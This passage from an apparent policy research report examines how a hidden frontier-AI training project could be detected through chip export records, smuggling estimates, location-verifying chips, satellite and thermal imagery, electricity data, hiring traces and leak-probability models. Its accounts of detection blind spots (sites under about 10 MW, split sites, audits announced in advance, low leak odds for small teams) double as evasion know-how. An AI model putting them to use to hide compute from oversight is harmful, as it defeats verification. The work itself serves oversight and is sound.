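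Officials noticed Megaspeed well before the public did. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Huang has said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The government did not confirm its criminal investigation until November 2026. The December indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed itself. According to Oreskovic, it appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling.

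It took about a year for any official to become suspicious, and after three years the authorities still have not established what happened to the chips. A supplier kept delivering chips for at least six months after Commerce began to look.

Information also moved slowly between governments. Teoh reports that Singapore's authorities said they had received little help from the United States in their 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because no foreign authority had sent credible evidence or a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. It described its visits to data centres where the subsidiary was a tenant as regular monitoring of the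 industry.

The case also raises doubts about relying on a vendor to police its customers. Huang has admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which he says continued after Nvidia stopped supplying the company. The charges do not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged smuggling.

### What end-use checks can and cannot catch

In one smuggling case listed by Epoch AI, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. An inspection only covers the time of the visit and doesn't prevent the owner from moving the chips later.

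Inspectors are also scarce. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double the $55 million a year that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had for enforcement. CNAS proposed that exporters notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner, including abroad. These notifications would let officials see when a buyer is accumulating chips from several suppliers, which no single supplier can see.

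### Seizures and public records

Recent seizures were much smaller than these two cases. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 servers, worth S$16.7 million, that a shipper had declared as "computer components". Officers at the same airport stopped 30 more servers on 15 October. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that the shipper had falsely declared these too, as electrical parts. Officials would not name the origin or destination, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), so no buyer, in China or elsewhere, has been established. In Singapore, prosecutors charged another executive in November over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

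The 102 servers seized in Malaysia would hold about 800 chips if each had eight, a common design. The false declarations matter more than the number of chips because customs officers can look for similar ones in other shipments, where a box of "components" worth $170,000 or more is unusual.

Researchers without access to government files have found similar traces. For *Covert Compute*, a report by the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts and through companies without the relevant credentials. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, totaling $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and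 2025. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported similar purchases in November.

Kondi counted only chips that a document named explicitly, and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments amount to about 0.5% of the sum alleged in the Supermicro case. Public records are good for finding routes and intermediaries, but a search of them can miss a very large buyer. For Megaspeed, whose imports were already public knowledge, Kondi instead used company registers to map a network of owners who may have ties to China. That approach would suit a hidden private project better, because the project would have to conceal its backers even if it imported its chips openly.

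### How much smuggling nobody sees

The only large body of evidence on how often diverted chips are discovered comes from the Chinese market. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated this figure from press reports of known cases. It also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

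Epoch AI's median estimate of all chip smuggling to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI averaged two calculations to reach the estimate.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were diverted from lawful supply chains, starting with the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. It reduced that sum for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for unreported cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000, so the estimate depends heavily on two sets of unproven allegations.

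The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the chips each sold, between about 200 and 12,000 a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI took much of the method and many of the inputs from CNAS, so the two organisations' similar figures for 2024 (169,000 and 136,000 chips) only weakly confirm each other. Averaging the two calculations narrows the final interval, but this is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, and both use some of the same press reports.

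The most important number is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, so each chip in a reported case represents about four smuggled ones. It based this assumption on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not on a direct measurement. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable for a smuggling ring but would not apply to a project that bought its chips once.

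Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, and the conclusion uses the same endpoints, but a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. A simplified version of the first calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others, then applies Epoch AI's 80% median for the accuracy of reports, which leaves about 153,000 H100e. The total is that number divided by the detection rate, so it depends heavily on which range is used.

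| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The discrepancy barely affects the median or the upper end. It changes the lowest plausible total by about a quarter, which is less than the uncertainty in the cases.

The dealer calculation is a partial check on the assumed 25% detection rate. If smugglers moved 700,000 H100e, the 153,000 in reported cases would be 22% of the total. But the calculation's interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million, which would put the detection rate anywhere from 7% to 67%. These rates should not be applied to hidden AI projects without other evidence. Smugglers have to find customers, so journalists can pose as buyers or talk to dealers. A project that kept its chips would not need customers, so journalists could not find it this way.

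### Chips that report where they are

Chips that can prove their location could make some of this inference unnecessary. In the simplest scheme, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from servers in several cities can narrow the area. In 2025, CNAS recommended a software version of this scheme and suggested that the Commerce Department make regular proof of location a condition of export licences.

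As of early December 2026, no US law requires advanced chips sent abroad to have a security mechanism. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would order the Commerce Department to require one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. By its account, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Negotiators are considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

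The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The closest product to mandatory tracking is optional monitoring software that Nvidia said in December 2025 it was developing. Customers who chose to install it would be able to see where their chips were.

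Rehman objects that the bill is too weak. Periodic audits can be announced, and an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. The Supermicro allegations support her, since the group accused of preparing dummy servers evidently had time to do so. The department could avoid the problem by choosing location signals instead.

The bill would do less about a hidden private project than about smuggling to China, because it aims to detect chips that have gone illegally to a "destination of concern". If the example project bought its chips lawfully and ran them in the country named on the export papers, every location signal would match the papers. Chips already delivered would also be exempt unless someone re-exported or transferred them. A location record could still help investigators who had access to it, because it would show 100,000 H100e in one place. They could then ask which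 company operated the site and for whom.

### How the example project's order would look

The example project could meet its needs with about 39,500 GB200s, or some 550 racks of 72 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia earned about $200 billion from data centres in 2025, roughly half of it from its largest customers. A $3.1 billion order placed within a year would be about 3% of what all the other customers bought, and some 25 times the size of the order that brought Nvidia's inspectors to the broker's site. Nvidia or a server builder would almost certainly know the buyer's name, and would ask about it.

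An investigator watching trade data would notice the order at once in a country without a data-centre industry, but could easily overlook it in a hub. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, according to the news site Tom's Hardware, so the whole order would equal less than two months of that trade. In March 2023 the figure was $3.4 million, and at that rate the order would have equalled 76 years of imports.

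The project might instead buy through intermediaries, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's, which would raise the bill to between $4.6 billion and $6.2 billion. Buying in small lots would create more records. The shipments Kondi found averaged about $270,000, and at that size the project would need more than 11,000 shipments, each with an invoice, a customs declaration and people who knew about it.

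Smaller projects would be harder to notice. The group that needed only 11,000 H100e after two years of better training methods would place an order of about $340 million. That is still large enough to interest a vendor's compliance staff, but in a fraud case that Singapore brought in 2025, $390 million of servers had already left the suppliers when police made arrests.

A project that used its chips itself would not show the signs that raised suspicion in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Its building would have room for the chips, and an inspector would find every server at the declared address. The project would therefore pass end-use checks, which are meant to find chips that have gone somewhere else. The remaining anomaly would be that a new company had bought several billion dollars' worth of computing and had no visible customers, which is also true of many lawful start-ups for a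 year or two. Vendors' files would still contain a delivery address, which investigators could compare with building permits, satellite images and electricity connections.

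## Finding the site from buildings, heat and electricity

An investigator who cannot get a project's address from its chip suppliers can still look for the building. The example project would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American households, and nearly all of that energy would leave the site as heat.

### Where a site this large can get its power

The project's peak demand of about 167 MW and its yearly consumption of about one terawatt-hour rule out the smallest grids. One terawatt-hour is roughly half a per cent of Malaysia's yearly consumption and a twentieth of Iceland's, and it is more than several of the poorest countries use in total. The government of a country with such a small grid would know about the project before anyone built it.

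The electricity also has to reach a single site. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), high-voltage transmission lines in the American grid carry tens to thousands of megawatts, the substations that serve neighbourhoods handle 10 to 100 MW, and each line leaving those substations carries roughly 6 MW. A neighbourhood substation could not supply the example project, so the project would need its own connection to the transmission network or a power plant on the site. A new transmission connection requires the grid operator's agreement.

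Within a country, an investigator can therefore start from the grid. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) grouped known American data centres into map cells and trained a program to tell cells with large sites from cells with small ones. The program used only data on the surrounding power infrastructure, such as the distance to transmission lines, substations and power plants. It classified 40 cells as having large sites and 151 as having small ones, and left three uncertain. Every cell already had a known data centre, so this does not show that the method can find an unknown one, but it does suggest that an investigator could leave most of a country's land out of the search.

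A site could also generate its own electricity, which would require a gas pipeline or another steady supply of fuel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. But only a few navies have such reactors, so a private group would more likely use gas turbines, which stand outdoors.

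The need for cooling and fibre rules out few countries. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, is building a 100 MW AI site in the desert climate of Ajman. Most training traffic stays between the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the external part, such as downloads of data and software, as modest and intermittent.

Physical requirements therefore exclude the smallest and poorest countries but few others, and no large data-centre market. They will exclude fewer countries each year. With the chips planned for Omaha in 2028, the example project could need only 20 MW of IT power and use less than a fifth of a terawatt-hour a year.

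### What a data centre looks like from above

Epoch AI, whose database supplied the Omaha figures, distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three, because its size depends on how much heat the computers produce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by a trained imagery analyst, describes the two main types. Cooling towers stand in rectangular blocks with large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans. These small fans are usually visible only in images where each pixel is less than 30 centimetres across.

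Backup generators are narrow boxes without fans, in evenly spaced rows along the walls. A large building with a pale, flat roof and nothing but lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

In the United States a substation is usually an open grey lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the Gulf it is often inside a building. A substation's size gives a rough idea of the site's power. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of one new substation as 150 MW. Satellite images later showed another of about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity. The utility had already said it expected to supply a further 150 MW.

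Any of these features can be missing. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers one of the largest AI sites in the world, with about 818,000 H100e, eight times the example project's computing power. The site cools its chips with outside air and has no external cooling equipment, so an investigator who looked only for fans would have missed it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips concentrate more heat in less space.

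Construction is easier to see than a finished data centre, because it changes a large area of ground over many months. The Federation of American Scientists followed the Ajman site through images from May 2024 to November 2025. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the images showed two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials, which could have been part of almost any construction job. By October, free images with pixels ten metres across showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it.

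On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised that the data centre would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the end of the first phase. Outsiders could check these claims without Khazna's help, using mostly free images, and the site was about the size of the example project's.

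But the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may look too generic to recognise. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering all of Malaysia once would cost at least $5 million. Analysts could spend less by using free images to find newly cleared land near transmission lines, then buying sharper images of only the most likely sites.

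### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. It then buys satellite images and searches local permit records.

The power estimate starts with a count of the cooling units. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. The estimate then follows from two formulas:

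- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead for the whole building

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers at Omaha, each with two 5.5-metre fans. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to a capacity of about 212 MW.

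Most estimates are made without such a permit. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and a further analysis suggested that four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those comparison cases, so the model may do worse on an unfamiliar design. When researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

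Permits help to correct such errors. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the generators' number and size. Epoch AI compared six sources, including permits, images and company statements, for one site in Abilene, Texas. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Many countries publish no such documents, so an investigator would often have to rely on images alone.

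For a hidden project, estimating computing capacity from power is less certain than estimating power from fans, because Epoch AI usually needs to know a site's owner to infer the type of chip. Suppose an analyst estimated that an unknown site had 119 MW of IT power, the example project's figure. If that estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 60 to 238 MW. A 60 MW site with the chips in Omaha's first building would have about 30,000 H100e, while a 238 MW site with the chips in Omaha's third building would have over 330,000. Supplier records showing which chips went to the site would remove much of this uncertainty.

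Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites Epoch has found were announced or reported by somebody, but it sometimes finds others by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, its researchers noticed unlisted Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. Researchers could find a hidden project the same way if it were built in an area that attracts other data centres.

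### Searching for sites nobody has reported

The best public evidence on searching by satellite comes from a 2025 classifier by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that separates data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

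Four misses are too few to show that smaller sites are undetectable. A program that found half of such sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis, and that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

Their account omits the number of sites above 10 MW and the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly labelled as data centres. The false-alarm rate matters just as much in a search of a whole country. Parshall estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings have an average load above 25 kW. Wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce more than 9,000 false leads. Clymer's result shows that large sites look different from other buildings, but not how much work it would take to find one.

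Koopmanschap and Barten explain why 10 MW might be the dividing line. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, while data centres at 1 MW use the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A building with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but most cooling towers serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a cluster of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious.

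| Size of site | Power draw | What is visible outside | If nobody conceals it | If the owner conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but investigators could not be sure none existed |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Investigators could not be sure none existed |
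| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The judgements about concealment rest on less evidence than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is very uncertain how much concealment an owner could achieve. They base their upper limit on a hidden cluster on the number of unaccounted-for chips, not on any test of detection. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that spreading a training run over many small sites would also weaken physical detection.

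The power figures in the table assume H100s. A 10 MW site would hold about 14,000 H100e with the chips in Omaha's third building, and about 50,000 with those planned for its fifth. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 MW, the largest cluster that could go undetected will more than triple by mid-2028. The example project would still exceed 10 MW then, but only by a factor of two.

At 100 MW, the number of places to check is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably an undercount. The total is certainly higher now, but a small team could still check who owns each one. Most would belong to known companies.

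### Searching electricity records

Electricity companies already search for customers who use far more power than they should. Many are cryptocurrency miners, whose computers run day and night like those of an AI project. An analyst can check a customer's average load and load factor (the average load divided by the peak). A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains continuously has one close to 1.

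Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s, with their cooling, would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. He also looked at how many ordinary buildings draw power as steadily as these chips would. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a national model of American commercial buildings, almost none did.

Parshall's figures suggest that few commercial buildings have a load that is both large and flat. This partly answers Koopmanschap and Barten, who argue that a continuous load of 100 kW or 1 MW would blend in with cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. But Parshall's samples contain few industrial plants, and chemical works and paper mills can run at a constant rate all year. The samples are also American, and a host country may have fewer smart meters.

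Utilities have used similar methods to find much smaller loads than the example project's:

- Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average load was above 3.8 kW. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice.
- Chelan County's utility in Washington State found home cryptocurrency mines in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in use, then fined or disconnected the customers.
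- In Russia, a flat that uses more than 30 to 40% of its apartment building's electricity can expect an inspector.
- Malaysia's national utility, TNB, detected 5,133 thefts of electricity through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

The Malaysian figure matters most here because data centres in Malaysia need not disclose their users. It shows that the utility there can find about a thousand illegal connections a year, but Parshall does not say how many of the thieves were mining cryptocurrency. The count also does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many thefts went undetected.

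British Columbia offers a better measure of success. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 GWh a year, nearly as much as the example project would use. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, put about 9,000 measuring devices on its network and compared the electricity entering each part with the total recorded by customers' meters. A large difference meant theft. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

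This comparison, which engineers call an energy balance, detects only theft. The example project would sign a contract for its 167 MW and pay the bills, so nothing would be missing from the totals. The utility would know the customer's address, the size of the connection and the name on the account. An outside investigator would have difficulty getting that information, since a utility has little reason to hand over a large customer's records unless a court or regulator orders it to.

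An investigator who obtained the electricity records would still have to work out what the customer was using the power for. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. Aluminium smelters also draw large, steady loads. Satellite images would rule out a smelter, but a cryptocurrency mine, like an AI data centre, has rows of cooling equipment and a large substation.

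A meter that takes more frequent readings might show whether the site is training AI or answering users' requests. Training alternates between heavy computing and short pauses in which the chips exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering requests produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down.

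In simulations where the operator was not trying to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate it would raise about three false alarms a day at a site that was not training, so an inspector would have to combine results from many five-minute samples. Other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off, and nobody has tested it on a real multi-chip facility. It needs at least two readings a second, but American smart meters record every 15 minutes or every hour, so someone would have to fit a new meter to the site's supply cable, with the owner's consent or an order from the host government. Inspectors could therefore use the method to confirm a suspicion about a known site, but not to search for an unknown one.

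### Turbines in Memphis and heat from space

Electricity companies have no record of power that a site generates for itself, but the generating equipment may be visible. In Memphis, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used gas turbines to help power Colossus 1 while it waited for a larger grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists reports that permits offered to the company in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines. Photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines.

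After public complaints, the company began dismantling the extra turbines, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs were decisive because there was a permit to compare them with, as having many turbines is not in itself an offence.

Everyone involved already knew where Colossus 1 was and who owned it, so the case provides little evidence about how to find a hidden site. But it shows that neighbours who object to noise or air pollution may pay for a flight that no government has ordered. The noise and pollution from turbines large enough for the example project would disturb people in any populated area.

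Ordinary photographs can show how many turbines a site has, but usually not which are running. Thermal cameras can show this because they record heat. In January 2026 the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of a large cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. Repeated thermal images could show when a finished building began to operate, or whether a supposedly idle one was in use.

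Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, whose camera later failed. A replacement went into orbit on 30 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal images of data centres as a subject for future research, and SatVu's image showed a site the company already knew about. Nobody has published a test of whether such images can pick out a data centre among the steelworks, refineries and power stations that also give off heat.

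### What the machines compute, and for whom

The Rockdale image also shows the main limit of physical detection. The site looks much like an AI data centre and releases its heat in the same way, but its machines mine bitcoin. Visible-light images cannot show chips, racks or anything else under a roof. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellites were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number and type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Both positions fit the evidence from Colossus 1, where estimates from cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published figure was 300 MW.

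Satellite or aerial images taken before the roof goes on can sometimes show, from the foundations, how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. Ground sensors near a suspected building can detect vibration from compressors and fans, which would help with an underground site. Neither method can distinguish a lab training its own model from a cloud company that serves thousands of customers.

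It is equally hard to tell from outside who owns or uses a data centre. Epoch AI says that it sometimes cannot identify the user even with a perfect analysis of the site. It lists Google as the owner of the chips at Omaha but says it is speculating that Google DeepMind, Google's own AI lab, uses the site. If researchers cannot be sure who uses a publicly known Google building, they will not learn from images who is behind one registered to an unfamiliar firm.

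Baker and colleagues therefore recommend using visible and infrared images together with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector could ask the operator for its contracts and computing records. For a private project, normally only the host country's authorities could order an inspection.

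## Watching the people: hiring, silence and whistleblowers

The people who run a cluster know what it computes, and satellite images can't show that. The example project would need 150 to 300 technical staff. Many would come from labs, universities and companies where former colleagues might notice they had left.

### Scarce skills

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training, while researchers decide what to try. Many companies employ people who can run servers or write ordinary machine-learning code, but far fewer people have kept a single training run going across tens of thousands of chips, or can judge from a small experiment whether an idea will still work at full scale. People learn these skills mostly by practising them, and few organisations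 have clusters large enough for that.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who have worked on frontier models. If about 20 organisations have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and each used 200 to 500 technical staff, then 4,000 to 10,000 people have worked on one. Perhaps a tenth of them, 400 to 1,000, have led important parts of the work. The example project could fill most of its technical jobs with newcomers, as DeepSeek did by hiring largely recent graduates of Chinese universities. But it would probably want 20 or 30 people who had done the work before, equal to 2% to 8% of those leaders.

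### The traces of a move

| Trace | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Job change | Readers of professional profiles, personal websites and code repositories | A new start-up or a career break |
| Work visa or residence permit | The host country's immigration service | Any employer that hires foreigners |
| Company filing | Anyone, where registers are public | An ordinary new firm; filings name directors but seldom staff |
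| Absence from conferences | Other researchers | No paper that year, or no travel budget |
| An end to publishing | Anyone with a database of papers | A move to a secretive lab |

When someone changes jobs, company filings can show who runs the new employer. A company that raises money privately from American investors usually has to file a public notice, Form D, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, listing its executives and directors. A billionaire who paid for the whole project alone would not need to file one.

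A single departure is weak evidence of a hidden project, because researchers often leave the leading labs for start-ups. If 20 experienced people left several labs within a few months and none of them named a new employer, that would be much harder to explain, especially if they all moved to a country without an AI industry.

Recruitment also reaches people who never join. If one in four candidates accepted, the project would have to approach 800 people to hire 200, leaving 600 outsiders who knew that someone had tried to recruit them. Each would know little, but an investigator who interviewed several could compare what the recruiter had told them.

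### Flyorov's inference

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, correctly inferred a secret project from a lack of publications. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, in which a heavy nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. Scientific Russia, a science news site, recounts that he came across some foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished, and that the scientists who used to write them had published nothing new either.

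Flyorov concluded that Western governments had classified the research because they were building a bomb. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the State Defence Committee, and to Stalin.

The inference was strong because the field had been so open. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the absence of new ones was a striking change. American physicists had in fact agreed in 1940 to hold back such papers. The usual authors had also stopped publishing on other subjects, which was further evidence, because scientists who had merely lost interest in fission would have published on something else. But many Western physicists had moved to wartime radar research, so the silence alone could not show whether the missing authors were working on a bomb or on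 radar.

Kaftanov later recalled that the letters were an essential factor in the Soviet decision to start a bomb programme, though he had received one himself and may have overstated their importance. Soviet intelligence had already reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, so Flyorov's inference supported what spies had found. The government also responded slowly. Stalin began only a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943, and in 1944 Kurchatov, by then its scientific director, complained to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory".

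### Why silence says less about AI

Anyone looking for AI researchers who have stopped publishing, as Flyorov did with fission physicists, would find many, most of them with lawful employers. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training methods out of its March 2023 technical report for competitive and safety reasons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs.

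Even labs that let in outside examiners keep a great deal secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help rival developers.

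The field is also much larger than nuclear physics was. NeurIPS, one of several big AI conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. The example project would remove at most 20 or 30 experienced authors, too few for any reader to notice a gap, so an investigator would have to follow named individuals.

Researchers at secretive labs usually say who employs them, so concealing an employer is more unusual than ceasing to publish. But founders often work in "stealth", without a public name or website, until they have a product or funding. AI founders seldom stay hidden for long, because they need to recruit. Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence about five weeks after he left OpenAI, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, introduced Thinking Machines Lab within five months of leaving. A team of a hundred with no public name after two years would stand out far more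 than a few founders who had been quiet for six months.

### Grimes's model of how secrets leak

Investigators would not need to interpret silence if somebody inside the project talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how likely that is. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, each insider has a small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. For N insiders the expected rate of exposure per year is

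φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

This version assumes a constant number of insiders. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with an integral for cases where the number changes, without altering his main results.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came to light.

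| Case | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | p per insider per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Flawed forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million. For 200 insiders, φ is then about 0.0008 a year. Over three years, L is about 0.25%, so the example project would almost certainly keep its secret. Grimes calculated that 251 people could keep a secret for 50 years with a 5% chance of exposure.

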